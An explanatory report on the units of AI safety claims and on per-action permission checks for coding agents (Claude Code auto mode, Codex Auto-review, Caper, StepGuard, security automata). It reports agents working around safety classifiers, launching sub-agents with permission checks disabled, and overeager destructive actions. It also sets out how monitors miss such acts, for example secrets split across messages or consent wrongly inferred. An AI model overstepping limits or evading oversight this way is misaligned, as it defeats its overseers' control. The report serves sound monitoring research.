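# Choosing the unit of analysis for AI safety assurance, from model weights to individual actions

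## What a safety claim says and the five units it can be about

AI safety assurance is the work of using argument and evidence to justify confidence in a stated claim about the safety of an AI system. "AI system" can refer to several things, and a claim that holds for one of them may not hold for another. For example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together on 9 November 2026, and they are the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic makes it available to all users. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply through verification programs for work in those two fields. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference between the two is that Mythos has more permissive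 safeguards.

So there are two safety claims about one set of weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds). The claim for Fable is roughly that the general public can use the model because its safeguards catch dangerous requests. The claim for Mythos is that the model is safe enough with fewer safeguards because Anthropic has vetted its users. If a member of the public gets around Fable's safeguards, the first claim is wrong but the second is unaffected. If a vetted laboratory has a malicious employee, only the second claim is wrong.

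The same split affects testing. Anthropic published its safety tests before release in the *System Card* (2026) for the predecessor pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For each test, it examined either Mythos, to see the model's underlying capabilities, or Fable, to see what an ordinary user would encounter.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. AI developers took the format from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, for instance that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test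 results. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. In the cyberattack example, the argument might be that the model would fail at the real attack because it failed at easier test tasks.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes a measured claim from a useful one. In its example from conventional software, engineers can measure that a particular kind of coverage test found no errors, but they want to know that the program contains no unreachable code. They need a theory of the test to get from the first claim to the second. In AI assurance, this step often also changes what the claim is about, which is easy to miss. For example, "The model refused all 500 harmful requests in our test" is about single responses from a model under test conditions, while "Customers cannot misuse our assistant" is about a product, its safeguards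 and months of conversations with people who can try again after each refusal. The first claim may well support the second, but only with an argument that connects them.

### What a complete claim contains

A complete safety claim has five parts: the property, the unit (the thing the claim is about), the setting, the acceptable level of risk and the period for which the claim holds. Developers often leave some of these unspecified, as outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case found. In 2025 DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Its top-level claim was that a model X in a deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case and found something missing from each of the five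 parts (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

The property was the avoidance of severe harm, but DeepMind set no threshold for "severe", so the reviewers had to use their own thresholds of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the unit, "AI model", meant the weights alone, the weights with the software and tools around them, or the whole arrangement including the people who oversee it. They also did not learn how many copies would run, or what would happen to the claim when DeepMind updated the model. The setting was "internal deployment", which might mean one laboratory or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The abstract gave the level of risk as "almost certainly incapable", while the diagram of the argument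 used the stronger "could not", and neither had a numerical target. The period of validity included "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable condition that would end it sooner. Barrett and colleagues considered this last gap fundamental because a developer spends those months improving planning and situational awareness, which make a product more useful but also make scheming easier.

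The review judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard of a real deployment decision, though the reviewers never established whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research. They found it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model and attributed its gaps to the state of the field, so other developers' claims are probably no more complete.

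Stating the level of risk requires two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An aviation engineer might state the first as a chance of failure below one in a billion per hour, sustained for 20 hours, and the second as 95% confidence.

The unit "per hour" is as much a part of the claim as the number before it. AI developers have not settled on an equivalent unit. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Three months later, the company reported that its monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is one stretch of output from the model. The two figures count different events, and even if they counted the same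 one, a reader could not compare them without knowing how many completions make up a session.

### The five units

The model is the trained weights, without the prompts, tools or safeguards around them. To do useful work, it needs a scaffold, which is the software that gives it prompts, memory and tools and runs it in a loop. A deployment is a model with its scaffold, permissions, safeguards and users, over a stated period. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model in at least two deployments.

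A session is one continuous interaction between a user and a deployment. Within it, the user may give several tasks to an agent, which is a model that pursues a task by taking steps of its own. Each task produces a trajectory, the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations. An action is one step that affects the world outside the model, usually a tool call, in which the model emits a command and the scaffold runs it.

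Four of these units are nested. A trajectory is made up of actions, a session may contain several trajectories, and a deployment consists of many sessions. The fifth unit, the model, is a component of a deployment, and the same model can be used in thousands of other, independently run deployments. A claim about the model therefore has the widest reach of the five, but it leaves out everything that a deployment's owner adds around the weights. Researchers also disagree about whether safety is a property that weights can have at all.

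From here on, this report uses one invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A firm gives its engineers a coding agent that reads the firm's code, edits files, runs tests and proposes changes. The engineers hold 1,000 sessions with it a day. Each session contains two trajectories of 150 actions each, so the agent takes 1,000 × 2 × 150 = 300,000 actions a day.

| Unit | In the example | How many | A claim about it |
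|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights that the firm licenses from a developer | 1 | The model cannot write a working attack on a well-defended server |
| Deployment | The agent as the firm runs it from January to March | 1 | The agent causes no outage of the firm's website in those months |
| Session | One engineer's continuous work with the agent | 1,000 a day | The agent still follows the engineer's first instructions at the end |
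| Trajectory | One task, such as repairing a bug | 2,000 a day | The agent does not weaken a test so that its repair will pass |
| Action | One command or one file edit | 300,000 a day | This command deletes nothing outside the project folder |

The claims in the table are all incomplete. A complete claim about trajectories might read: "The firm is 95% confident that from 1 January to 31 March, with the agent's present permissions and no more than 1,000 sessions a day, the agent will send a password or access key outside the firm's network in fewer than one in 100,000 trajectories." At 2,000 trajectories a day, there would be 180,000 trajectories over the 90 days, so the claim allows fewer than 1.8 expected leaks. If the firm lets the agent start publishing software packages in February, it needs a new claim because the setting has changed, even though the weights are the same.

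### Where the borders blur

Real systems sometimes cross these borders, most plainly through memory. For example, the coding agent might save a note on Monday that the security tests are slow and safe to skip, then read it on Thursday in a session with a different engineer. The agent made the mistake on Monday, but the damage happens in Thursday's session, and a reviewer who opens only that session's record sees an agent following its notes. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to specify whether long-term memory, among other things, was inside or outside the system under review.

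Sub-agents, helpers that a lead agent starts and directs, make it unclear what counts as one trajectory. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, or even more than a thousand. An evaluator could count a lead agent with 1,000 helpers as one trajectory or as 1,001. If a single helper does something harmful, the failure rate for that task is 100% on the first count and about 0.1% on the second. Either count can work, but the safety claim has to specify which one is used. A helper may also run under different restrictions from its lead. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled.

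A deployment may also contain more than one model. In most Claude applications, Fable 5.2's safeguards pass a flagged cybersecurity query to an older model, Opus 4.8, and a flagged biology query to Opus 5. Developers who call Fable from their own software have to configure this fallback themselves. A person who believes they are talking to Fable may therefore be reading another model's answer, and tests on Fable's weights cover only part of what the product can produce. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications also depend on a model that a third party maintains and may update without the owner's control, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration it tested. If the coding agent's supplier replaces the weights in February, the engineers may not notice that the evidence from January describes a different system from the one they are now using.

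Even an action is a less definite unit than it seems. One tool call can correct a spelling mistake and another can run a script that rewrites 10,000 files, but each counts as one of the day's 300,000 actions.

### The claim, the evidence window and the point of intervention

The unit of a claim is easy to confuse with two other features of a safety check. The evidence window is how much history and context the check uses to reach a verdict. The point of intervention is the moment when the check can still stop or change something. A firm can choose each of the three separately.

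Suppose the coding agent, 80 actions into a task, is about to delete a folder named "old_data". Seen alone, the command looks like ordinary tidying. But a monitor (a program, model or person that reviews behaviour and flags or blocks some of it) reads the whole transcript so far, finds an early instruction from the engineer to keep that folder for an audit, and blocks the deletion. The unit is one action, the evidence window is the trajectory so far, and the point of intervention is just before the command runs. The safety claim is about the action rather than the trajectory, even though the monitor read the trajectory, because the verdict covers only that command. It leaves open whether the other 149 actions, taken together, amount to something the engineer would object to.

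The firm could instead let the agent work freely and have someone review the day's transcripts at night. With the same unit and the same window, the reviewer would reach the same verdict on the deletion, but several hours after the folder was gone. The opposite combination, a wide claim supported by narrow evidence, is also common. A firm may claim that no trajectory leaks a secret but rely on a filter that checks each outgoing message separately, which an agent could pass by sending an access key in three pieces.

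Data retention also limits the window. Anthropic by default requires 30-day retention of data from Fable models for safety monitoring, and a monitor cannot review a transcript that wasn't kept. This hardly matters for a claim about one command, but it could determine whether anyone can check a claim about what a user has been building up to over several months.

How useful a correct verdict is depends on the point of intervention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which presents the company's argument about catastrophic risk as numbered claims, separates asynchronous monitoring, which runs alongside the work or after it, from blocking interventions. Blocking interventions include sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), classifiers that stop an action, and review of proposed code changes. The report also makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats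 from the use of Anthropic's models inside the company. The coding agent's firm would have good reason to do the same. If the night reviewer finds that the agent deleted a folder, the firm can restore it from a backup, provided it has one. If the agent posted an access key on a public website at ten in the morning, the firm can cancel the key that night, but it cannot take back anything a stranger used the key to copy during the day.

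## Checking a single action before it runs

Nobody can recall a leaked access key, so a check against leaks has to come before the command runs. Developers of coding agents first gave this job to the user, with the agent showing the command and waiting for approval. People soon approve such prompts out of habit. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of them according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, or that plans give them more to disagree with.

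An approval prompt may also show too little for the user to judge the action. In 31 of the 290 incident reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains. In 80 of the reports, users had switched to automatic approval. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and Microsoft has argued that people should be asked to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model make most approval decisions.

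### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode has three tiers. A fixed allowlist lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and the user can add narrow rules, such as one allowing a code formatter to run. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without review, because version control keeps the earlier text and the user can inspect the change later. All other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one before it runs. These actions include shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, file operations outside the project and the launch of sub-agents.

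The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same input again in the second stage and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

In the March design, the classifier read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose because a plausible excuse in it might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed tool output because hostile instructions usually enter through files and web pages (prompt injection). Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching unwanted actions in Anthropic's tests. Showing it tool calls alone produced the fewest misses, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the design is that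 if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

The classifier compares the action with a list of forbidden kinds of act, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security or skipping a review. The user can authorise some of these acts by asking for them specifically. Under Anthropic's current rules, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. A request cannot authorise anything in the "hard deny" category, which covers sending data to outsiders, so the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

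When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs, which have no user to ask, at that threshold. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the blocked action now stays blocked and the agent keeps working. A safety claim that relies on the agent stopping after repeated blocks therefore holds only when a user is there to respond.

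### The March results and the problem of consent

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful ones that it lets through. In an "overeager" action, an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

| | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | False negatives, 52 real overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
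|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage runs only on actions the first has flagged, so it can lift a block but never add one. This removes false alarms but increases misses, because the second stage sometimes lifts the block on a dangerous action. Anthropic accepted the additional misses to keep the product usable. If the rates held for all 300 actions in one of the coding agent's sessions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 25, enough to reach the limit of 20 and hand control back to the engineer. The two stages together would wrongly block about one.

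The 17% is less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the deletion or force push as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. In one case, it took "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as consent to a force push. In another, it took the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that worked better overall.

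Consent is hardest to judge when a request is vague, and the classifier did much worse on vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, which used 128 server administration requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope or level of risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones. About a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which did not go to the classifier. Among the 160 that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do not think the two results conflict. A firm whose engineers give vague instructions should probably expect a miss rate above 17%, though neither test shows how far above.

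Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier using some of the results of a test by the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

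### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies first on a sandbox. By default, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands locally, without network access. Actions within these limits run without review. The agent must request approval for anything beyond them, and in Auto-review mode a second agent decides in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what triggers a review: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, some calls to outside tools, and visits to new websites.

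The reviewer reads a shortened transcript and the exact request. Unlike auto mode's classifier in its March design, it sees tool output and the agent's visible messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but it also reads text that might contain a hostile instruction. It can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, a person would have faced 720 prompts. The snapshot is evidence about convenience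 more than safety, because it does not show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

For safety, Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer denies. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for three kinds of prompt injection. When they included every kind of prompt injection, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, the second figure fell to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer allowed cases that it rated as not serious, and the researchers often agreed with that rating. Both sets were synthetic, because ordinary work at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions to test on. The reviewer also scored 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, but the unit there was the trajectory. The reviewer succeeded if it would have rejected any action in a trajectory, even if it would have allowed several harmful actions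 first.

Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn (the work that follows one message from the user). In the snapshot the reviewer denied about 1% of requests, so ten in 50 is about 20 times the usual rate. The rule adds a little evidence about the trajectory to a check on single actions, because a cluster of denials suggests that the agent keeps trying to do something it should not, while a single denial may be a false alarm.

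### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a miss rate of 10% or 17% is acceptable depends on how well people would do in the classifier's place. In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison it had commissioned. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

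The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Both missed 110. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap is large enough that an independent repetition would probably produce the same ranking, but several features of the design favour the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a careless click. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is in judging consent. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the 1,053 trials would provide less evidence about dangerous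 commands in general. In a post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checks beat constant prompts, but he points to the 11% that auto mode missed and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

The comparison is also with users who approve actions out of habit, and a careful reviewer might do far better than 13.6%. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who really examines each command. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

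### What counts as one action

So far, an action has been one command or one edit, but one command can start any amount of work. Under auto mode's instructions, the classifier should judge a command by its effect rather than its surface text. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, it evaluates the program. In Code Mode, a newer feature, the agent writes a program that calls several tools, and the classifier reviews the program once before it starts but doesn't review the calls inside it. A program that makes 40 calls therefore counts as one action for the classifier but 40 in a log of tool calls. Two firms with the same agent could report very different error rates per action just because they count actions differently.

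An approval or denial can cover a single action or something broader. In auto mode, a user's approval normally covers only the action that the user named. In Codex, a user can overrule a denial for one exact action and one retry, and the reviewer may still refuse. The scope of a denial is harder to define. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, contrasts a ban on reading a password file with a ban on anything that requires the password. Auto mode and Codex both return a denial with an instruction not to pursue the same result in another way. This extends the ban from the action to the result, but only as far as the agent complies.

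A further difficulty is that the same command can have different effects in different projects, so an approver that reads only the command cannot always tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a project. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history because of how someone wrote the build instructions.

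Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, runs a command before judging it. It saves a snapshot of a closed environment with no network access, executes the command there and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. An approver model then reads a short report of these effects alongside the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the snapshot if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the harmful tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. It blocked just as many when a model predicted the effects from the code, apparently because a prediction left the approver unsure.

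Wu and colleagues also ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, and the share of the dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. An OpenAI model did the judging in the runs behind both figures, so the 62.7% is not a miss rate for auto mode as Anthropic ships it. Caper monitors only one execution, and a program may behave differently the next time. It also cannot undo the effects of anything that leaves the closed environment, so the network has to stay off.

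Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it, and gives the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a code upload is going to a public or private destination, because an upload that is routine when the destination is private can be a leak when it is public.

### Whether the user allowed it

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, offer a theoretical explanation of why consent is so difficult. When a chatbot produces harmful text, the harm is in the text itself, and a model can learn to recognise it. With an action, the harm lies in the relation between the authority the action uses and the authority the user granted. The same command to delete user 7731 is correct if an administrator asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a web page.

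Under one definition, an action *a* is safe if it meets three conditions. Competence means that *a* accomplishes what the user intended. Restraint means that *a* uses only authority within the set *A* that the user granted, written auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*. Resistance means that *a* does not follow an adversary's instructions. The usual benchmark score, which counts whether a model refuses malicious requests and complies with benign ones, does not measure restraint. An agent that needs one folder but takes access to the whole account gets the same score as one that takes access only to the folder.

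From this, Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot put action safety into a model's weights, and that a check outside the model has to compare each action with what the user authorized. They cite an experiment in which a model refused planted instructions to delete an account before it was trained to reject planted instructions, but obeyed them in 78% of attacks afterward. In another study, models without this training used no more authority than necessary in under 15% of requests.

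The conclusion is too strong for resistance. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against recent Claude models with no permission check at all. With auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three models tested, but the check had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave way in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% under Auto-review, so for that model the safeguards outside the weights did much of the work. (OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.)

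Li and Zhao's argument holds up better for restraint and fits the errors Anthropic found. A user's messages contain part of the grant, which is why auto mode's classifier reads them, but rarely all of it. An engineer who asks the coding agent to tidy a folder has not listed what it may delete. Li and Zhao want the outside check to be mechanical, which would require a complete list, and they consider writing one for open-ended tasks an unsolved problem. Auto mode and Auto-review avoid the list by having a model infer the grant from the conversation, but the model can infer it wrongly.

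In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) try to improve that judgement by training a small model of the same name. The model receives the user's request, the available tools, everything the agent has done so far and the action it proposes next. To produce training examples, they generate a trajectory with a known first unsafe action. They keep everything before that action and generate two other continuations, one in which the agent declines and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. Because the history is identical, the model has to learn from the action itself. They also add harmless trajectories that use the same tools, so that the model doesn't learn to treat a tool as suspicious in itself.

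StepGuard judged 84.8% of single actions and 83.0% of complete trajectories correctly. Other guards' accuracy differed much more between the two. AgentDoG scored 74.1% on trajectories and 52.5% on single actions, while TS-Guard scored 71.5% on trajectories and 84.0% on single actions. A firm that wants to block actions therefore needs test results on single actions, even if a guard does well on complete trajectories. As a live guard on two prompt-injection benchmarks, StepGuard cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, and the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points. On a third benchmark, which measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

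StepGuard would still make too many errors for the coding agent. In one set of tests, it misjudged 21.6% of the safe cases. If everyday work were as difficult as those tests, it would wrongly block about 65 actions in a session of 300. Most everyday actions are easier, but Zheng and colleagues have not tested the guard on longer workflows or against attackers who adapt to it.

### The claim that a block rate supports

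With evidence of this kind, the coding agent's firm can make a claim about a listed kind of irreversible act. Suppose it writes 300 test commands that no engineer has asked for and that would delete shared data or send secrets outside its network, and the classifier blocks 270. The firm can then be 95% confident that the classifier blocks at least 86% of such commands, provided that real ones resemble those in the test. The firm also has to name the version of the classifier it tested. Anthropic's March figures, including the 17%, describe an earlier version that ran on its model Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default and has a longer list of blocked acts.

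For acts that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that blocks matching commands before the classifier sees them. A user's request cannot override the rule. It supports a firmer claim than the classifier does, but about a narrower set of commands.

How much harm gets past a classifier depends on how many harmful commands the agent attempts, as well as on the share the classifier blocks. If the classifier blocks 90% and the agent attempts ten in a quarter, one gets through on average. If the agent attempts 1,000, about 100 get through. The block rate also doesn't account for actions that never reach the classifier, or for harm that results from a series of individually harmless steps.

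Trębacz and colleagues write that auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", because a model that hides its intent could make its requests look harmless, and the reviewer doesn't see what happens inside the sandbox. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning. Anthropic points out that a model with concealed motives can still be blocked if its action breaks a rule, since the rule applies whatever the motive. But Anthropic's 86% figure would apply to such a model only if the test commands had included some from a model trying to deceive the classifier.

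## Which properties show in one action, one trajectory or only many trajectories

An agent can leak a password even when a check on individual actions classifies every command correctly. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) give the example of an agent that reads an internal document and then sends an email. Each action is safe on its own, but they count the sequence as a data leak if the document contains credentials. They call this pattern safety drift, and most of their paper is about predicting it before it happens.

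Their definition starts from a trajectory τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ), where aₜ is the agent's action at step t and oₜ is what it observes afterwards. Safety drift occurs when

safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every t, yet τ violates a safety property.

Whether the definition applies depends on contextₜ, the "immediate context" used to judge the action. If contextₜ contains the whole trajectory so far, a competent judge would call the email unsafe, and the definition would no longer apply. A wider evidence window solves the problem here, as it did for the deletion of the "old_data" folder. For some other properties, no window within a single trajectory is wide enough. Computer scientists distinguished these two kinds of properties in ordinary software long before AI agents existed.

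### Conditions on a step, safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as the set of all executions that have it. An execution σ is an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, they extend its execution by repeating the last state forever.

The simplest properties are conditions on a single action. A reviewer can find out whether the coding agent deleted anything outside the project folder by checking each of its 150 actions separately, in any order.

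A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. If it does happen, there is an identifiable point at which the violation is complete and nothing later can repair it. Let σᵢ be the first i steps of σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every possible continuation β. Conditions on a single step meet this definition, but so do rules that depend on history. Suppose the coding agent may spend at most $500 per task on rented servers, and it places orders of $60 each. No order is too large by itself, but the ninth takes the total to $540, and the violation is then complete. (The term is narrower than "safe" in everyday speech. A rule against capital letters in file names is also a safety property.)

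A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite execution α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. An example is the rule that an agent eventually cancels every temporary access key it creates. An agent that has taken 10,000 actions without cancelling a key could still cancel it later, so no finite record can prove a violation.

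Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule might require that the agent publish nothing until the tests pass and that the tests eventually pass. The safety part forbids publishing early, and an agent that does nothing satisfies it. The liveness part requires the tests to pass eventually, so the agent has to do the work.

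Liveness is easier to check after the fact because real trajectories end. A reviewer can see from the finished record whether the agent cancelled its keys. A firm can also turn the rule into a safety property by adding a deadline, such as "within 50 actions". Once 50 actions pass without a cancellation, no later step can undo the violation.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches one execution and can only halt it. Such a monitor has to decide from that execution alone, without knowing what the system might have done in others. It also can't see later steps, so it has to stop an execution that currently breaks the policy, even if a later step would have corrected the violation. And it has to reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that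 any policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property. The monitor therefore can't enforce the rule about eventually cancelling keys, since halting the agent would only guarantee that it never cancels them.

A monitor that can only halt the agent also cannot enforce some safety properties. If the agent must cancel a key within ten minutes, halting it does not keep the deadline from passing. If the agent must cancel the key within 50 actions, the monitor can halt it after the 49th, which technically satisfies the rule but leaves the key working. A firm that wants to ensure the key is cancelled needs a monitor that can cancel it.

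*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents whose tool calls are irreversible. A check can enforce a safety policy without blocking anything permitted if it can evaluate its conditions exactly and has enough memory to distinguish permitted histories from forbidden ones. Ray's example of a policy that such a check cannot enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The check must allow or block the payment at once, but an allowed payment may never be confirmed, and a blocked one might have been. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy.

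### An automaton for the credentials example

Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata, machines that change state as they read each step and reject any step for which they have no transition. An example in the 2000 paper forbids sending messages after reading a file, and needs only minor changes to fit the credentials case. The adapted automaton starts in state q₀ (credentials not read) and can move to q₁ (credentials read).

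| Current state | Agent reads the credentials | Agent sends something outside | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Allow, move to q₁ | Allow, stay in q₀ | Allow, stay in q₀ |
| q₁ | Allow, stay in q₁ | Block | Allow, stay in q₁ |

Suppose the coding agent emails a status report, reads the credentials file, edits a setting and emails a second report. The check allows the first three actions and blocks the fourth, even if the two emails are identical. It doesn't need to reread the transcript, because it stores one bit that records whether the agent has read the credentials file. Any trajectory that breaks the rule must include a send in state q₁, and the check blocks every such send, so checking single actions is enough to ensure that the whole trajectory follows the rule.

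Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested memory of this kind on a live agent. They gave Qwen3-30B, a small open model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made almost no difference (20 of 60). A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs, but it was given the exact limit, which a firm would first have to write down. Most agents lack even this kind of memory, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the defences shipped with them as mostly rules about single calls.

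The automaton also blocks harmless messages. Once the agent has read the credentials, it can't even send "all tests passed". Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy than the one you wanted also enforces the one you wanted, but rules out some harmless executions, and the extreme case is a policy that permits nothing. *Tether* (2026) includes a narrower rule, which forbids uploading a copy of a sensitive file unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. This works if the agent writes and copies files through separate, clearly labelled tools. But many coding agents work mainly through a general-purpose shell, where every action is a line of text and the rule can only be approximated.

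Whoever writes the automaton must also list every way of reading credentials and every way of sending data. For a coding agent, sending includes uploading code, installing a package from an address that contains the key, and opening a link that contains the key. The automaton can also miss a violation if its memory covers only one agent or one session. If a helper agent reads the file and the lead agent sends the email, and each has its own automaton, each automaton records only half of the violation. The violation is also split if the agent saves the password in its notes and a new automaton starts in q₀ with the next session.

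### Properties that need several trajectories

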